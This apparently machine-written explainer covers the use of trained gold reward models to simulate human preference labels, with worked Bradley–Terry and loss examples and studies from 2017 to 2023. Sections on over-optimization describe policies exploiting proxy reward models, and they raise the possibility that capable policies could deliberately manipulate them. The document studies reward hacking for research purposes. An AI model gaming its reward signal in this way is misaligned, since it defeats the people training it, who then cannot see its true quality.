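# Using a trained gold reward model to simulate graded human preferences and to evaluate reward models

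## Reward models, preference labels and simulated annotators

A gold reward model is a trained model that stands in for human annotators, who read two responses from a language model and record which one is better. Researchers treat its judgments as the truth for the length of an experiment. They use it to label a large set of response pairs, train smaller models on those labels, and then measure how closely the smaller models reproduce its judgments. Because its output is numerical, researchers can give the same pair a two-way label or a finer one, such as "slightly better" on a five-step scale. They can therefore study how much a reward model gains from labels that also record the strength of a preference, which is hard to study with people.

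### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses people prefer. They usually start from a language model, remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and attach a small component, the head, that turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the head starts with random weights and training adjusts the head and the language model together.

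Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. Annotators first compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model (the policy) to earn higher scores. This last stage needs far more judgments than people could supply. A single run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) required scores for about 307,000 responses, over 600 steps with 64 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt.

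Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) used it with n = 500 in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* to compare reward models across more than 12,000 experimental runs. They chose it over reinforcement learning because it needs no tuning and because fine-tuning a separate language model for every run would have taken too much computation. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* that developers also use reward models to select training data, for instance by fine-tuning a language model only on the highest-scoring responses.

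### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

Annotators may rate a response on its own, but the common practice is to train on relative comparisons, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject. The training data then contain no target scores. Each entry holds a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label z that records the outcome of the comparison. Getting from comparisons to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related, and most reward modelling borrows one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability p that an annotator prefers the first response depends on the two rewards r as follows:

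p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as the first response's score rises further above the second's. A reward of 2 means nothing by itself because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 12 and 11.

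Suppose a reward model gives the first response 2 and the second response 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73: the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will pick the first response. Training compares this prediction with the label through the cross-entropy loss, a number that is small when prediction and label agree. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, use a form of it that accepts any label between 0 and 1:

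loss = −z · ln(p) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − p)

If the label is 1, only the first term remains, and the loss is −ln(0.731), or 0.31. If the label is 0, only the second remains, and the loss is −ln(0.269), or 1.31. If the label is 0.5, the loss is half of each term added together, or 0.81.

| Label z | Loss when p = 0.73 | Slope (p − z) | Score difference with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | None: the loss keeps falling as the difference grows |
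| 0.8 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.73 | None: the loss keeps falling as the second response pulls ahead |

The slope in the table is the rate at which the loss changes with the score difference. Training moves the difference in the direction opposite to the slope, so a label of 1 widens the gap between the two scores, a label of 0.5 narrows it, and a label of 0 pushes it strongly toward reversing. If the label is strictly between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest at a finite difference, which for 0.8 is 1.39 because σ(1.39) = 0.8. With a label of 0 or 1 there is no such minimum, so training keeps moving the difference in the same direction, however far apart the scores already are.

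Bradley and Terry's formula suits players who compete many times. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. A reward model therefore has to learn patterns in the text that hold across many prompts.

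### Hard, soft and graded labels

A hard label records only which response is better, with 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 used directly as the training target for the preference probability. A graded label, which Liu and colleagues call ordinal feedback, comes from a short ordered set and shows both the direction and strength of the preference. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale for human annotators: A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better. A tie enters the loss as 0.5.

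If 73% of people would prefer the first response in a pair, the pair's soft label is 0.73. Its hard label is 1 or 0, depending on whom the researchers ask. If the allowed labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the pair's label might be 0.5 or 1.

On a graded scale, "slightly better" can mean that one person mildly prefers the first response or that a modest majority of people prefer it. The loss requires a number, which Liu and colleagues interpret as the share of people who prefer the first response. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would think the first response better.

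### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers usually grade a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing yields 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores has no effect, so scores of 2 and 1 count the same as scores of 1.01 and 1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly needs to get the order right, because two reward models that rank all responses in the same order will choose the same winner in best-of-n selection, however their scores are spaced.

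The human labels in a test set may differ from the true order of the responses. If 73% of people favour the first response in every test pair, and each pair is labelled by one randomly chosen person, no reward model can have an expected accuracy above 73%. If researchers instead use a gold reward model and label the response with the higher gold score as preferred in every pair, the maximum rises to 100%. The accuracy calculation excludes ties, since neither response is preferred.

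### Why researchers simulate annotators

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of serious preference data at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars and treats a six-week contract of about $500,000 as a small one. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimates a much lower cost of $0.67 per labelled example, based on an older price list for Google's annotation service. Even at that rate, labelling 80,000 pairs once would cost about $53,000, and labelling them on three different scales would cost about $160,000. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton cited this expense as their reason for using a gold model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

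People also disagree, mostly for reasons other than error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the individual annotations behind two public datasets. Preferences diverged in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, where three to five people did. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like the length or complexity of a response, or a prompt that could be read in two ways. So if an experiment with human labels found no benefit from a finer scale, the cause could be the scale or the particular annotators who used it.

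A fair comparison of scales also needs the same pairs labelled separately on each scale, and researchers rarely have such data. Developers who collect graded labels often merge them into two categories before training, as happened with an early eight-point scale that Lambert mentions. Merging does not recover how people would have answered a two-way question, because a tie does not show which response the annotator would have picked if forced to choose.

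The hardest obstacle is that nobody observes the true preference probability. Liu and colleagues define it over everyone who uses the language, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) likewise treats one annotator's label as a single random draw from that population. Adding annotators improves the estimate slowly. If the true probability is 0.73, an estimate from four annotators has a standard error of 0.22. A hundred annotators would reduce it to 0.04, but would cost a hundred times as much as a single label.

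When researchers use a gold reward model, they define the true preference probability for the experiment as the one its scores imply. They can compute this probability for every pair of responses and draw as many labels from it as they like. Asghari and colleagues built their "human feedback simulator" this way, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores of two responses into a probability, then drew a simulated choice at random with that probability. If the gold scores were 2 and 1, the first response would have about a 73% chance of being chosen.

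### The experiment in five steps

Studies of this kind differ in their details but share an outline.

1. Choose a gold reward model. Researchers tend to pick one that is larger or stronger than the models they will train. Asghari and colleagues wanted simulated choices more complex than anything their own 9-billion-parameter models could produce, on the grounds that real human choices may be too.
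2. Score the pairs. The gold model gives each of the two responses a number. Wang and colleagues averaged the normalised scores of two gold models, and the pairs that this average could separate made up a training pool of 111,515.
3. Turn the scores into labels. The simplest rule marks the higher-scoring response as better. To get graded labels, researchers first compute the oracle probability, the chance that the first response is preferred according to the gold scores, and then convert it into a label with two, three or five levels. A temperature, by which they divide the score difference, sets how decisive these probabilities are.
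4. Train proxy reward models on the labels. To compare label types, researchers train one group of proxies on each type and hold the pairs and the training procedure fixed.
5. Measure the proxies. Pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs is the usual test, often with a second set of pairs from a different source. With 20,000 training pairs each, the three proxy families of Wang and colleagues reached 0.866 (Qwen), 0.797 (Llama) and 0.786 (OLMo). Researchers can also use a proxy for best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning and then score the chosen responses with the gold model.

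### Gold reward models and prompted judges

Another way to replace annotators is to show a general-purpose language model the two responses and ask which is better. This prompted judge relies on its general abilities and the wording of the instructions, whereas a gold reward model has been trained on preference labels specifically to judge. The output format is a less reliable way to tell them apart, because the generative reward models that Zhong and colleagues describe also write their verdict as text. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses one as its gold model. It has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as the labels, and then frozen. It answers only "A" or "B", which is not enough for an experiment on graded labels, although some researchers extract a score from the probability that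 the model assigns to each answer.

Papers use the term "gold reward model" loosely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses "gold RM" for a trained Skywork reward model in its experiments with smaller policies and for GPT-4.1 Nano, a general-purpose model, in those with larger ones. The choice of gold model affects the labels. On 444 test pairs, Wang and colleagues found that their two gold models agreed with each other 91.4% of the time, while two prompted Gemma 4 judges agreed with the combined gold score 85.4% and 86.4% of the time. Replacing the gold score with one of those judges would have changed about one label in seven. In 2024, *Generative Reward Models* reported that prompted judges did worse than trained Bradley–Terry reward models, by 9 to 36%, on the kind of data those reward models had trained on. Judges have improved since then,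 but a model trained on a dataset's labels still has an advantage in reproducing that dataset's preferences.

Gold reward models also differ from the people they replace. The one that Raychev and colleagues trained agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of held-out pairs, and they describe it as a learned reference, not an independent measure of human taste. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) used a gold model for summaries in place of a human annotator, with a validation accuracy of 0.736. Some of that shortfall must come from disagreement among the annotators themselves. Overconfidence is a separate problem that directly affects graded labels. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the gold model that Liu and colleagues used. It gave the higher-scoring response an average preference probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators clearly agreed on a winner, and still 0.76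 on pairs that most annotators had marked as ties.

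## From scripted annotators to a trained gold reward model, 2017 to 2022

The simulated annotators of 2017 were short programs that compared two stretches of behaviour and picked the one that earned more reward. They could be short because a video game already keeps score and a physics simulator already tracks how far a robot has moved. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected labels from both such a program and people on the same tasks, so they could compare the two directly.

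### Labels from a game's own score

The researchers wanted to train agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without showing them the reward. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, a tie or "can't tell". Choosing "can't tell" removed the pair from the training data. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the predicted reward summed over each clip. At the same time, they used reinforcement learning to train the agent on the reward model's output.

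For the synthetic labels, a program replaced the person and always chose the clip with more true reward. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned nothing, and the program then returned a tie. Christiano and colleagues remark that ties still give the reward model a good deal of information, provided they are not too common. The researchers also used the true reward to grade the finished agent. To keep the comparison with people fair, they removed the robotics tasks' penalty for large torques, because people cannot see torques in a video clip.

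On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents that learned from the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than the true-reward agents, perhaps because the learned reward was positive for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Atari, agents trained with 5,500 human labels did about as well as agents trained with the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that human error, inconsistency between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling may explain the difference.

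Human labels worked better than the program's in two tasks. Annotators of the four-legged Ant robot were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this was more useful than the simulator's own bonus for staying upright. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gives points only for passing one. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. These comparisons are rough because each human-label result comes from a single training run, while each synthetic-label result is an average of three or five, and because one of the researchers supplied the human labels for two of the robotics tasks.

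The program also made it easy to compare kinds of label. In one test it reported each clip's total reward, and the reward model learned to predict that number instead of the outcome of a comparison. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of rewards varied widely. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better across games. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people give them more consistently than they give scores. The test could not measure this advantage, because a program gives both with perfect consistency.

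### Imperfect annotators in B-Pref

A program that always picks the higher reward is a poor model of a person. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error when fitting the reward model, by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answered at random. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, put the imperfections into the simulated annotator itself. Their annotator handles each pair of clips in four steps, where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total true rewards:

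1. If R₁ and R₂ are both below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. If |R₁ − R₂| is below a second threshold, δ_equal, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise it picks the first clip with probability σ(β(D₁ − D₂)), where D₁ and D₂ are totals that can give more weight to the end of a clip.
4. With probability ε it reverses its choice, to imitate an accidental error.

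The constant β sets how reliably the annotator follows the reward. It is an inverse temperature, so β = 0.5 has the same effect as halving the difference. If D₁ exceeds D₂ by 2, the annotator picks the first clip 88% of the time at β = 1 and 73% of the time at β = 0.5. At β = 0 the annotator chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability that it picks the clip with the higher total approaches 1.

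Short-sightedness enters through D, which for a clip of H steps with reward r_t at step t is:

D = Σ γ^(H − t) · r_t

With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With γ = 0.9, each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so the first step of a 50-step clip has about 0.006 times the weight of the last.

Lee and colleagues tested six annotators, changing one setting at a time to isolate its effect.

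| Annotator | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, all others 0 | Always picks the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Picks at random, with odds that depend on the reward difference |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Discards pairs in which both clips earn little |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Calls close pairs equal |
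| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The Equal annotator produces an early form of three-level label. It turns one underlying number, the reward difference, into a label z by means of a threshold:

z = 1 if R₁ − R₂ ≥ δ_equal

z = 0.5 if |R₁ − R₂| < δ_equal

z = 0 if R₁ − R₂ ≤ −δ_equal

In the 2017 experiments, the program recorded a tie only when two clips earned exactly the same reward. Here researchers can adjust how large a difference still counts as a tie. Because reward scales differ between tasks, Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 10% of the current agent's average reward over a clip of the same length. If the agent averages 20 points per clip, differences under 2 points are ties. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so a difference that counts as a clear preference early in training can become a tie later.

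Lee and colleagues trained two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. They divided each agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and used success rates for the arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly with the Stoc and Mistake annotators, whose labels can be wrong. Using 0.95 and 0.05 as training targets instead of 1 and 0, a common remedy for wrong labels, helped only slightly.

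On Quadruped, the harder walking task, the Equal and Skip annotators produced better agents than the Oracle, which never errs. The Equal result is consistent with how the loss works, since a hard label would keep pushing apart the scores of two clips that earn almost the same reward. Another result on Quadruped also suggests that tie labels help. When the algorithm chose the pairs it was least certain about, the Equal annotator called more of them ties, yet the agents earned higher returns than with other ways of choosing pairs. However, Lee and colleagues were testing algorithms and did not compare label scales across a range of thresholds.

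### Why text needed a trained annotator

Open-ended text has no built-in score, and no short program can tell whether a summary is accurate or a reply is helpful. Researchers had used formulas that measure a text's overlap with a reference text, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that used BLEU as the reward and added several error models to imitate human behaviour. B-Pref later took a similar approach for robots.

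Word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE are weak substitutes for human judgment. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used ROUGE to select the best of n summaries, with n up to 2,048, and had people judge the selected ones. These summaries were significantly worse than those selected by reward models, and their quality appeared to start falling at a much smaller n.

Ziegler and colleagues instead used a trained model as the annotator, a small classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. They used its log odds, the input to its final sigmoid, as the true reward. A language model wrote continuations of book passages, and the simulated annotator always chose the one with the higher reward. Optimising the language model against a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as optimising it directly against the classifier.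 Because they knew the true reward, they could also estimate the score of the best possible policy at a given distance from the original model. Their policies fell well short of that score after two million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

They then had people pick the most "positive and happy" of four continuations. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of contexts. The classifier had learned to recognise favourable product reviews rather than cheerful fiction. However, it always gave the same answer, while people often disagreed. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired annotators only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

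Small experiments still use sentiment classifiers. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses one trained on a standard text model as its ground truth, adds random noise to the scores to imitate a person's choice, and lets the simulated annotator reject both responses.

### A reward model as the gold standard

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which OpenAI published on 19 October 2022, moved from a single quality such as sentiment to general instructions. Its gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train language models to follow instructions using human feedback. The proxy reward models used the same GPT-3 architecture and ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because their accuracy was close to chance.

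A policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, generated pairs of responses to a wide range of prompts. The gold model scored both responses in each pair, and the researchers always labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred, however small the difference. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% to measure validation loss, which left 90,000 for training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports only, in a footnote, that sampling labels according to the gold model's confidence gave noisier results. Some extra noise is expected, because if the gold model assigns the higher-scoring response a 0.55 probability of being preferred, a sampled label contradicts its ranking 45% of the time. Always choosing the higher-scoring response avoids these contradictions but is less realistic, since human labels do contain them, and later studies reintroduced the noise.

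### Rescaling the proxies against soft labels

Labels that always favour the higher gold score are miscalibrated because they omit the probability of that preference. Suppose the gold scores differ by 0.2 in one pair and by 3 in another. The oracle probabilities are 0.55 and 0.95, but both pairs get a label of 1. Training on these labels lowers the loss as the proxy's predicted probabilities approach 1 for both pairs, even though the first was nearly even. The proxy's score differences can therefore be on a very different scale from the gold model's.

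The researchers corrected for this after training by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant c. They chose c to minimise the usual cross-entropy loss on a validation set, using the gold model's soft labels as targets.

Suppose a proxy gives two responses scores that differ by 4, while the gold scores differ by 1. The proxy's predicted probability is 0.98 and the soft label is 0.73. Multiplying the proxy's scores by 0.25 makes the two probabilities agree. One constant applied to a whole validation set can correct only the overall scale, so pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly stay wrong.

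The rescaling makes proxy and gold scores comparable on one graph. For the same purpose, the researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero. The rescaling does not change which response a proxy scores highest, so it has no effect on best-of-n selection or pairwise accuracy. The researchers expected hardly any effect on reinforcement learning either, because their optimizer, Adam, is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

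The researchers used soft labels only for this correction. They trained the proxies in the published results on hard labels, so they did not test whether soft or graded labels would have produced better proxies.

### Over-optimization

For their main measurements, the researchers used each trained proxy to improve a policy and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. This is called over-optimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

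Researchers had seen the effect before but could not measure it well. In one of the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to endless rallies. In language models, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, the training reward climbs steadily while other evaluations peak and then decline, and the answers become wordy and confident without becoming more helpful.

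One example from the 2022 study uses a 12-million-parameter proxy for best-of-n selection among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused reply about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
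| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked one that it scored far higher and the gold model scored far lower. The gold score recovered at large n, though results for a single question are more erratic than the average over many. In the last row, the gold model wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, which counts as an improvement in this experiment.

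### The two fitted formulas

To plot gold score against the amount of optimization, the researchers needed a measure of how far a policy had moved from its starting point. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that these formulas fitted the average gold score R:

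Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this β is unrelated to the one in B-Pref. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to n of about 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

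The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it held. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The constants changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use one value of α for every proxy size and vary only β. They could therefore estimate the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

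Reinforcement learning covered much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain or the same amount of over-optimization. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

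### Why the gold score falls

Some loss is inevitable whenever a proxy contains random error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score s is then:

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. The researchers call this regressional Goodhart, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The proxy overestimates the gold score, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score, so this effect cannot make the gold score fall.

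*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. Optimization leads the policy to write text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's judgments are no longer reliable. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. The paper associates regressional Goodhart with α and extremal Goodhart mostly with β. One reader of the accompanying forum post doubted that the effects separate so neatly. According to the reply, only part of the regressional effect can be cleanly isolated, and the rest is "a bit blurry".

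On this account, collecting fresh labels as the policy changes should help, because the proxy is then trained on the kind of text it has to judge. With k rounds of labelling, the fitted formula predicts a gain of β · d · ln k in the final gold score. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption.

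The most disputed result concerns the KL penalty, a common safeguard that lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Stopping training early worked just as well. A forum commenter objected that this cannot hold in general, because a large enough proxy with enough data would closely match the gold model, so anything that raised one score would also raise the other. The reply was only a guess that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to cover the same distance and that the extra steps have some odd effect. The researchers were less confident in this result than in their others because it appeared sensitive to training settings.

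*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later examined whether the pattern depends on having a separate reward model. It studied methods such as direct preference optimization, an alternative to the usual sequence of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning.

### How much data a proxy needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. A model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Averaged over proxy sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, so the limit was the number of distinct comparisons rather than the number of training steps.

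Beyond the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster. But larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to cross the threshold. The researchers noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their setup. The threshold also matters when comparing label types, because two kinds of label could look equally useless on a training set of a thousand pairs even if one is better.

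The researchers also hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, even if one was small and trained on a lot of data and the other was large and trained on little. They plotted validation loss against the gold score after best-of-1,000 selection and found what they call weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis held, a test on held-out pairs could replace a full optimization run, using less compute. Later studies revisited this possibility.

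### What the gold model leaves out

The forum discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* distinguishes three gaps between a policy's training signal and what people want. The reward model may fail on new kinds of text, it may fit its own training data imperfectly, and the data may misrepresent what people intended. An experiment with a gold model measures the first two gaps but cannot measure the third, because it defines the gold model's labels as correct. The forum post suggests that the third gap is plausibly most of the difficulty in specifying the right objective for an AI system.

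Ziegler and colleagues had encountered that gap with human labels. Their summarization model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet annotators preferred its output to human-written summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspected that annotators checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. A gold model trained on such labels would also favour copying, so evaluations against it would count every proxy that learned the same preference as a success.

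Another concern is that the gold model and the proxies are too similar. In the 2022 study they shared an architecture, and reward models tend to make correlated errors. When a proxy and the gold model make the same error, the experiment does not detect it. The version of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2023 adds a warning that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimization, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The largest proxy in the study had half as many parameters as the gold model.

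Nearly all the evidence also comes from one setting, the InstructGPT prompts and models, although the researchers saw similar-looking curves on WebGPT, which answers questions using a web browser. They cautioned against extrapolating to much more capable policies, because theirs were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and a policy that could do so might not follow the fitted curves.

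## Adding noise and choosing the gold model, 2023 to 2026

The labels in the 2022 study always favoured the response with the higher gold score. People are less consistent, so in 2023 researchers began adding errors to the gold model's labels. Most chose a gold model much larger than the models they were training. Both choices can change which training method appears to work best.

### Three rules for a hard label

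Let Δ be the amount by which the better response's gold score exceeds the other's. Researchers have used three rules to turn Δ into a hard label:

- Always pick the higher score. The better response wins with probability 1.
- Flip a fixed share ε of the labels. The better response wins with probability 1 − ε.
- Sample the label from the Bradley–Terry model. The better response wins with probability σ(Δ).

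Suppose the gold scores differ by 0.2 in a close pair and by 3 in a clear one. The table shows how often each rule contradicts the gold ranking and what score difference a proxy would learn from a very large number of that rule's labels.

| Rule | Errors, close pair | Errors, clear pair | Learned difference, close pair | Learned difference, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0% | 0% | No limit | No limit |
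| Flip 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Sample | 45% | 5% | 0.2 | 3 |

Flipping and sampling both produce errors in about 25% of labels across the two pairs. Flipping spreads the errors equally across both pairs, while sampling puts about nine-tenths of them on the close pair.

The learned differences follow from the cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the proxy's predicted probability for a response equals the share of labels favouring it. With 25% flipping, that share is 0.75 for both pairs, so the proxy would learn a difference of 1.10 for each, since σ(1.10) = 0.75, and treat a nearly even pair and a lopsided one alike. Sampled labels let it recover the gold model's own differences. Each sampled label records only which response was preferred, but many labels together show how strong the preference is. A proxy usually sees each pair once, so it has to learn this strength from similar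 pairs.

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped, they still favor the better response on average. This may be why *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models lost little performance until 30 to 40% of their labels were flipped. With 40% flipped, the learned difference in the example shrinks to 0.41, but pairwise accuracy depends only on its sign. Performance also declined gradually in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where a reward model scored 0.804 on the RewardBench benchmark with 25% random label noise and 0.757 with 50%.

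Fixed flipping remains common, partly because it needs no gold scores and so works on human-labelled datasets. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) used flip rates of 0, 20 and 40% on three public preference datasets.

### Noise and over-optimization in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on learning from human feedback, used prompted language models as annotators instead of a trained reward model. The simplest annotator, a single GPT-4 prompt, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but it was much more consistent. Variability, measured as the average error of one annotation against the majority vote of three others, was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for the GPT-4 prompt.

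To add variability, they built a pool of 13 annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, using different prompts and examples. Two of the prompts told the model to prefer longer or shorter answers. The pool's variability was 0.26. Flipping 25% of its labels raised this to 0.43, somewhat above the human figure. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which match the original label half the time. This also halved the cost of annotation.

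The researchers then trained reward models with 0, 17.5, 25 and 35% of labels flipped, and used them for best-of-n selection. Over-optimization first appeared at 25% and generally grew with the flip rate. In a separate test, a single GPT-4 prompt with flipped labels produced over-optimization, but the pool of 13 without flipped labels did not. Label noise therefore accounted for most of the effect, and differences between annotators accounted for much less.

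Noise also changed which method looked best. Best-of-1,024 selection appeared much better than PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with labels from the consistent GPT-4 prompt, but PPO did better with human labels. People preferred PPO's answers to Davinci003's 55% of the time, compared with 51% for best-of-1,024. Across all the systems tested, the ranking from the noisy simulator had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback, or 0.94 when counting only the systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves.

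The match with human over-optimization is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose 25% noise as the lowest tested rate that produced the effect. The 2022 study also found over-optimization without noise, using smaller proxies and much larger values of n. Labels that are realistic enough for comparing methods can still be poor training data. People preferred a PPO model trained on the noisy simulated labels to Davinci003 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before PPO training and 50% for PPO with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt.

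### Flipped labels from a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used the 25% flip rate with a gold reward model. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the AlpacaFarm researchers had trained it on human preferences. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A policy wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the researchers made two versions of the labels, one without errors and one with 25% flipped.

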